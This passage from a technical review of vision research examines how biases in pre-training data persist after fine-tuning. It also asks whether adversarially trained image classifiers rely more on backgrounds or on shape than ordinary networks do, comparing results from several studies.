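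On every target task tested, the square caused more errors after pre-training on images with squares than after clean pre-training. The effect was strong when only a new head was trained and weaker after full fine-tuning. Other architectures were less affected than ResNet-18 by full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Adding squares to more of the source images made the original network more sensitive to them but did not consistently increase the effect after adaptation.

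They explain the inherited bias by the same property of gradient descent that underlies Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem. If no target image contains a yellow square, gradient descent doesn't change the weight a linear classifier gives to yellow squares.

Salman and colleagues then placed squares at random on target images from all classes, so the square did not help predict the label. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the bias, but training only a new head did not remove it completely. The extractor may have mixed the square with useful features, as in the skin images.

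Salman and colleagues also tested biases that could occur naturally. In one experiment, people appeared with every dog but never with a cat in the source images. The network was still sensitive to people after adaptation to 970 images of cats and dogs without people. In another, the task was to tell old from young faces in CelebA. In the source data, 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. They adapted this network to 10,000 new faces with equal numbers of old and young people of each gender. It remained more sensitive to gender than a network with balanced pre-training, even after full fine-tuning.

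Ordinary ImageNet pre-training has similar effects. Laying a chain-link pattern over CIFAR-10 test images pushed the predictions of networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 toward one class, though CIFAR-10 has no class for fences. The pattern did not affect networks trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights.

### Changing the target data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic about correcting inherited bias. They pre-trained one network to classify gender and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They fully fine-tuned all four on 1,024 CelebA images for each of 11 other attributes, and measured bias as the difference in false positive rate between women and men.

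Pre-training on gender made the resulting model more biased than the most biased control for four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). Inherited bias was more likely when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the target data and was harder to recognise than gender. It also weakened with more target images. The difference between gender pre-training and the control disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

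They then changed the target data so that, in one test, only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women. They started from MoCo, an image model that other researchers had pre-trained without labels. AUC measures how well the classifier ranks images with the attribute above those without it, and 1 is perfect.

| Share of women among fine-tuning images with the attribute | AUC | Difference in false positives, women minus men |
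|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The test data kept the original share of 20%. Raising the training share to 30% cut the bias by about two fifths without lowering AUC, and raising it to 40% nearly eliminated the bias. Reweighting existing images instead of collecting new ones also reduced the difference, from −0.45 to −0.34 at 30% and −0.17 at 40%, with small losses in AUC.

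### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky attribute their different conclusion to the fixed layers in the experiments of Salman and colleagues. This accounts for only part of the evidence:

| Bias in the source data | Target data | New head only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | No squares | Persists | Persists, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dogs | Squares at random | Persists in part | Removed |
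| People appear with dogs, not cats | No people | Persists | Persists |
| Old men and young women over-represented | Age balanced within each gender | Persists | Persists |
| Pre-training on gender | 1,024 CelebA images | Not tested | Persists for 4 of 11 attributes |

For the yellow square, it seems to matter that the target data contain the spurious feature without the correlation and that training can change the extractor. To remove a bias involving people from a set of cat and dog photographs, it would be better to include people equally often with each animal than to remove every person. Removing them leaves nothing in the data to correct the network's response to people.

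The age experiment met both conditions, but the bias still persisted. A lack of images probably wasn't the reason, since 10,000 is more than the 4,096 at which the inherited difference disappeared for bags under the eyes. The bias may have persisted because the source and target tasks were the same. A feature that combined age with gender would already classify most target faces correctly, so fine-tuning would have little error left to correct. Wang and Russakovsky's source tasks differed from their target tasks, so their networks had to learn more during fine-tuning.

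The studies also measured different things. Salman and colleagues compared biased with unbiased pre-training, which isolates the inherited bias. Wang and Russakovsky did the same in their experiment with 11 attributes. But in their experiment that changed the share of women, the −0.46 included bias that the network had learned from the target data, where 80% of the people with the attribute were men. The improvement shows that better target data can reduce the total bias, but not how much of the reduction came from removing an inherited shortcut.

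Pre-training does not always leave a network more biased than training from random weights. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet rely somewhat on where an object appears in the picture, but that after fine-tuning they relied on position slightly less than networks trained only on the target data.

Full fine-tuning cannot be expected to remove a shortcut that still works on the target data. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a chest X-ray transformer in which one attention head read the annotations in the corners of the images. The head did this on 123 test images before fine-tuning, 122 after fine-tuning of only the last two layers and the classification head, and 121 after full fine-tuning. The hospital data followed consistent annotation conventions, so reading the corners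 still helped with the task.

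## Shortcut reliance measured in adversarially trained networks

To test whether adversarial training changes how much a network relies on shortcuts, researchers have to compare robust and ordinary networks with the same architecture and training data. Moayeri and colleagues did this for twenty robust networks, with image backgrounds as the shortcut. Their regression theorem suggested that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features, especially under ℓ2 attacks. Other researchers tested similar networks and found that adversarial training shifts them from texture toward shape, which sounds like the opposite result.

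### The twenty networks

The networks came from the collection that Salman and colleagues trained on ImageNet. They are ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models, with each architecture adversarially trained at each of five ℓ2 and five ℓ∞ budgets. The baselines are ordinary networks with the same architectures. The table shows accuracy on clean ImageNet images, first for the ℓ2 budget and then for the ℓ∞ budget.

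| ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 69.8% | 75.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.5/255 | 67.4% / 66.1% | 74.1% / 73.7% |
| 0.5 | 1/255 | 65.5% / 63.5% | 73.2% / 72.1% |
| 1 | 2/255 | 62.3% / 59.6% | 70.4% / 69.1% |
| 3 | 4/255 | 53.1% / 52.5% | 62.8% / 63.9% |
| 5 | 8/255 | 45.6% / 42.1% | 56.1% / 54.5% |

The most robust networks are about 20 to 28 points less accurate than the baselines, which complicates every comparison between them. But the ℓ2- and ℓ∞-trained networks in each cell have similar accuracy, so differences between those two are easier to interpret.

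### Swapping the background

ImageNet-9 groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. One version takes the background from another image of the same class, so it still fits the label, and the other takes it from a random image. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

The gap was larger than the baseline's for nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

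On Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues trained a new head for each network on the standard, biased training set, keeping the extractor fixed to preserve its robustness. They then compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. The gap was larger than the baseline's for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks, and it grew almost steadily with the budget.

The ℓ2 results are consistent, but five or six networks out of ten is about what one would expect if ℓ∞ training had no overall effect on background reliance.

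The Waterbirds gap also depends on the head, which was trained on data where the background predicts the label. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the head on balanced data removes much of the problem in ordinary networks. The same test on robust extractors would show whether they represent the birds poorly or the head just gives too much weight to the background.

Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests on a wider version of ResNet-50, again with ten robust networks. The network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap on ImageNet-9 that was 50% larger than the baseline's. They also compared one ℓ2 network with an ordinary one for each of five other convolutional architectures, and report that these comparisons support all their findings.

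Some robust versions of the wider network had smaller gaps than its baseline, possibly because a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose. But Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that ℓ∞ training sometimes seems to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which their theory doesn't explain. The two-feature analysis by Wang and colleagues allows for such a reduction, but its prediction depends on how well each feature separates the classes. They note that this is hard to measure in real images, so it is hard to check whether the analysis explains the ImageNet results.

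### Photographs taken in people's homes

ObjectNet contains photographs that workers took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other damage to ImageNet photographs, which affects both the object and the background and leaves the correlation between them intact.

Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on these datasets by its ImageNet accuracy. The ratio was roughly the same for robust and ordinary networks on ImageNet-C, but lower for the robust ones on ObjectNet. They conclude that adversarial training hurts performance on new data specifically when the data break a spurious correlation.

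This evidence is weaker than the evidence from background swaps, for two reasons. First, the ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy can fall just because a network is less accurate. If every network lost 35 points on ObjectNet, one with 75% accuracy on ImageNet would keep 53% of its accuracy, while one with 55% would keep only 36%. Second, ObjectNet changes more than the background. A chair lying on its side has a different outline, so a network that relies on outlines may fail even if it ignores the background.

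### Adding noise to the object or the background

Another way to measure reliance is to damage one part of an image and see how much accuracy falls. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built a dataset for this called RIVAL10. It has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with the outline of each object marked. They added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths, and calculated the relative foreground sensitivity:

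RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)).

Here a_bg is accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg is accuracy with a noisy object, and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. Suppose a network has 80% accuracy with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects. The average is 70%, so the largest possible gap is 60 points (100% and 40%), and the score is 20/60, or 0.33. A score below zero means noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

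Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of any group tested, well below ordinary ResNets. All the networks had a new linear head and at least 90% accuracy on clean RIVAL10 images, so the low scores weren't due to worse performance on the task. The result surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked background reliance to adversarial vulnerability.

*Salient ImageNet-1M* allows a similar measurement on the original ImageNet classes, without adding a new head. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) used it to test 42 models on 226,000 images from 985 classes, and also found that adversarially trained ResNets were less sensitive to the core regions.

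Moayeri and colleagues applied both measures to their twenty networks. Larger ℓ2 budgets lowered both scores, but larger ℓ∞ budgets lowered the RIVAL10 score and not the *Salient ImageNet-1M* score. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with 1,000 classes, a smaller change can make a background fit the wrong class, so the shortcut offers less protection against an ℓ∞ attack. This fits their theorem, in which ℓ∞ training favours spurious features only if they are large, but they didn't test the explanation directly.

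The noise tests may be flawed. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) found that a robust AlexNet, an early image network, has smoother first-layer filters than an ordinary one, and that these filters block much of the random noise. A robust network may therefore still recognise an object's outline under noise that hides its texture. This would raise a_fg and lower the score even if the network used the background no more than an ordinary network does.

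A second test on RIVAL10 avoids this problem by leaving the object untouched and painting the background grey. Robust ResNets were among the networks that lost the most accuracy, as were SimCLR networks, which learn from unlabeled images. Heat maps meant to show which parts of an image a network relies on matched the object's outline about equally well, on average, for all the models, even though the models differed widely in foreground sensitivity.

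### A background that helps under attack

If robust networks rely more on backgrounds, a reliable background should help them withstand attacks. In the colour-shift experiment on CIFAR-10, a reliable spurious feature made ordinary networks more resistant to attacks.

Moayeri and colleagues also tried this with natural backgrounds. They fine-tuned each network once on ImageNet-9 images with matching backgrounds and once on those with random backgrounds. They tested each version on the kind of image it was fine-tuned on, with and without an attack. For robust networks, the attack had the same norm and budget as in pre-training.

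Matching backgrounds raised both clean and robust accuracy for every network, and nearly always raised robust accuracy more. Someone judging these networks by robust accuracy alone would therefore prefer the data with the shortcut.

### Less texture, more shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When shown a cat with elephant skin, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

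Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether adversarial training reduces this reliance on texture. They trained ResNet-18 networks in different ways and tested them on stylised images, which keep an object's shape but replace most of its texture. To check that lower clean accuracy didn't explain the result, they included an undertrained network with ordinary training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy on stylised versions of the images the network had classified correctly.

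| Training | Caltech-256 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% / 16.8% | 72.0% / 7.3% |
| Ordinary, undertrained | 69.0% / 9.8% | 60.4% / 7.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 | 79.1% / 22.1% | 69.4% / 18.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 66.4% / 19.8% | 54.4% / 18.8% |

Adversarial training helped on both datasets, while undertraining did not. The smallest budget had about as much effect as the largest, though it gave almost no robustness against the attack tested (1.7% robust accuracy on Caltech-256, compared with 31.2% for the largest). The shift away from texture therefore doesn't require much adversarial robustness.

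Chen and colleagues tested three architectures on the cue-conflict images. When a network chose one of the two cues, ordinary networks chose shape about 25% of the time and robust ones about 67%. They also altered ImageNet photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Change to the image | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Cut into tiles and scrambled | 58.0% | 34.5% |
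| Textures replaced | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Reduced to pure black and white | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Reduced to silhouettes | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| Noise, blur, weather and other damage | 56.9% | 48.8% |

Scrambling an image destroys its overall shape but keeps much of its texture, so it hurt the robust network more. The robust network did better when the texture was gone, though it still misclassified most silhouettes. It did worse on images with ordinary damage, so relying on shape did not make it better at handling unfamiliar images in general.

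### Whether robust networks really use shape more

The cue-conflict score is a ratio, so it can rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* to argue for measuring the two abilities separately.

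They also found that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When ordinary ImageNet networks could choose any class, they identified the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. The new test, REFINED-BIAS, uses 6,000 images from 20 classes, each identifiable by either a clear shape or a clear texture. The same kinds of network identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures in these images.

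Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50 networks, 12 of them adversarially trained. On the old test, adversarial training produced a large, statistically significant shift toward shape (p = 0.00005). On the new test, it made no significant difference to the balance between shape and texture (p = 0.489), and it didn't increase the networks' use of either cue.

This casts doubt on the cue-conflict results but isn't conclusive. Kim and colleagues assumed before the comparison that adversarial training should favour neither cue, and they count the agreement with this assumption as evidence that their test works. Their measure also includes images that a robust network would misclassify anyway because of its lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, and in that test the robust network recognised far more silhouettes. Robust networks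 may be better at recognising an object they know when its texture is removed, but not at recognising shapes overall.

Relying more on shape isn't always better. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks using the cue-conflict test. Across all of them, a stronger preference for shape was correlated with lower ImageNet accuracy. Among the adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy and recognition of sketches and artistic renditions were highest in those that relied about equally on shape and texture.

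### How both findings can be true

The texture tests measure which properties of the object a network uses, while the background tests measure whether it uses the object or its surroundings. A network that relies less on texture can rely more on both shape and the background.

Suppose a network's evidence that a photograph shows a gull consists of 5 units from the feathers' texture, 3 from the bird's shape and 2 from the lake. Adversarial training then cuts the texture's contribution to 1, because a small perturbation can easily disturb it, and leaves the rest unchanged:

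| Source of evidence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 5 (50%) | 1 (17%) |
| Shape | 3 (30%) | 3 (50%) |
| Background | 2 (20%) | 2 (33%) |

After adversarial training, a network favors shape when shape and texture conflict. The background also makes up a larger share of the information it uses, so removing the background does more harm. The network hasn't become better at using shape or background, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that adversarial training doesn't increase the use of shape.

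*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) also supports this account. It reports that most layers of adversarially trained networks are more sensitive to smooth changes in patches of colour or to shading around edges, while most layers of ordinary networks are more sensitive to what looks like unstructured noise. Both the outlines of objects and large areas of water, sky or forest survive when fine detail is lost.

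CLIP shows a similar combination without adversarial training. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models rely more on shape than ordinary models do, though ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet weakens this preference. On RIVAL10, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that training like CLIP's generally made models less sensitive to the object relative to the background. Ordinary CLIP is also not adversarially robust, despite its preference for shape.

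Texture can also be a core feature, since fur and feathers help identify an animal's species. A network that stops using texture hasn't necessarily given up a shortcut.

### Other explanations for the larger gaps

Lower clean accuracy is the most obvious alternative explanation, but it cannot easily explain the RIVAL10 scores, since all those networks were at least 90% accurate. It also doesn't explain why ℓ2 training increased background reliance more consistently than ℓ∞ training, because the paired networks had similar ImageNet accuracy. However, the background tests lack a control like Zhang and Zhu's undertrained network. An ordinary ResNet-50 whose training was stopped at 56% accuracy might also rely more on backgrounds, because it would be worse at recognising the objects.

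The results may also depend on which networks were tested. The main comparison uses only fairly small convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, all from one collection with nearly identical training settings. Gavrikov and Keuper make the same point about the adversarially trained networks in their study. Testing more networks from the same collection makes the result more certain for that training procedure but gives little evidence about others.

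Backgrounds are also the only natural shortcut that Moayeri and colleagues isolated. Adversarial training might have a different effect on reliance on smaller or fainter shortcuts, such as a hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray or the noise from a particular camera.

### Training against both problems

One approach is to aim the attacks at the shortcut. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (Rothberg et al., 2019) let an attacker change only background pixels. This lowered the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 95.17% to 59.26%, and that of an MNIST network from 99.19% to 0.08%. On both datasets, networks trained on images with attacked backgrounds were more accurate than ordinary ones on both natural and attacked images, whereas adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on natural images.

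This teaches a network to ignore small, harmful changes to the background, but it may not teach the network to ignore a whole lake or forest. Neither MNIST nor CIFAR-10 has a known background shortcut like the one in Waterbirds.

*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses images changed just enough to alter a classifier's decision while still looking like realistic images from the dataset. Training on these counterfactuals raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 12% compared with training on the original images. Networks trained on other perturbations, including ones made with PGD, still focused heavily on the background. The higher worst-group accuracy doesn't show that the networks also resist attacks.

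Research on larger models has also mostly measured one property at a time. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 public vision-language models from 16 families, trained on 24 datasets. It tested them on CelebA and on UrbanCars, where the type of car correlates with both the background and a nearby object. The size and curation of the training data predicted resistance to these shortcuts more reliably than other design choices did.

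The study did not measure adversarial robustness. The comparison of ΔCLIP, TeCoA and FARE measured accuracy under attack but not reliance on a known shortcut. Running the CelebA and UrbanCars tests on those three models would show whether the pattern in small ResNets also holds for vision-language models. A fair test would include a model with the same architecture and training data as ΔCLIP but trained without adversarial examples, since differences in the amount and quality of data could otherwise hide the effect of adversarial training.
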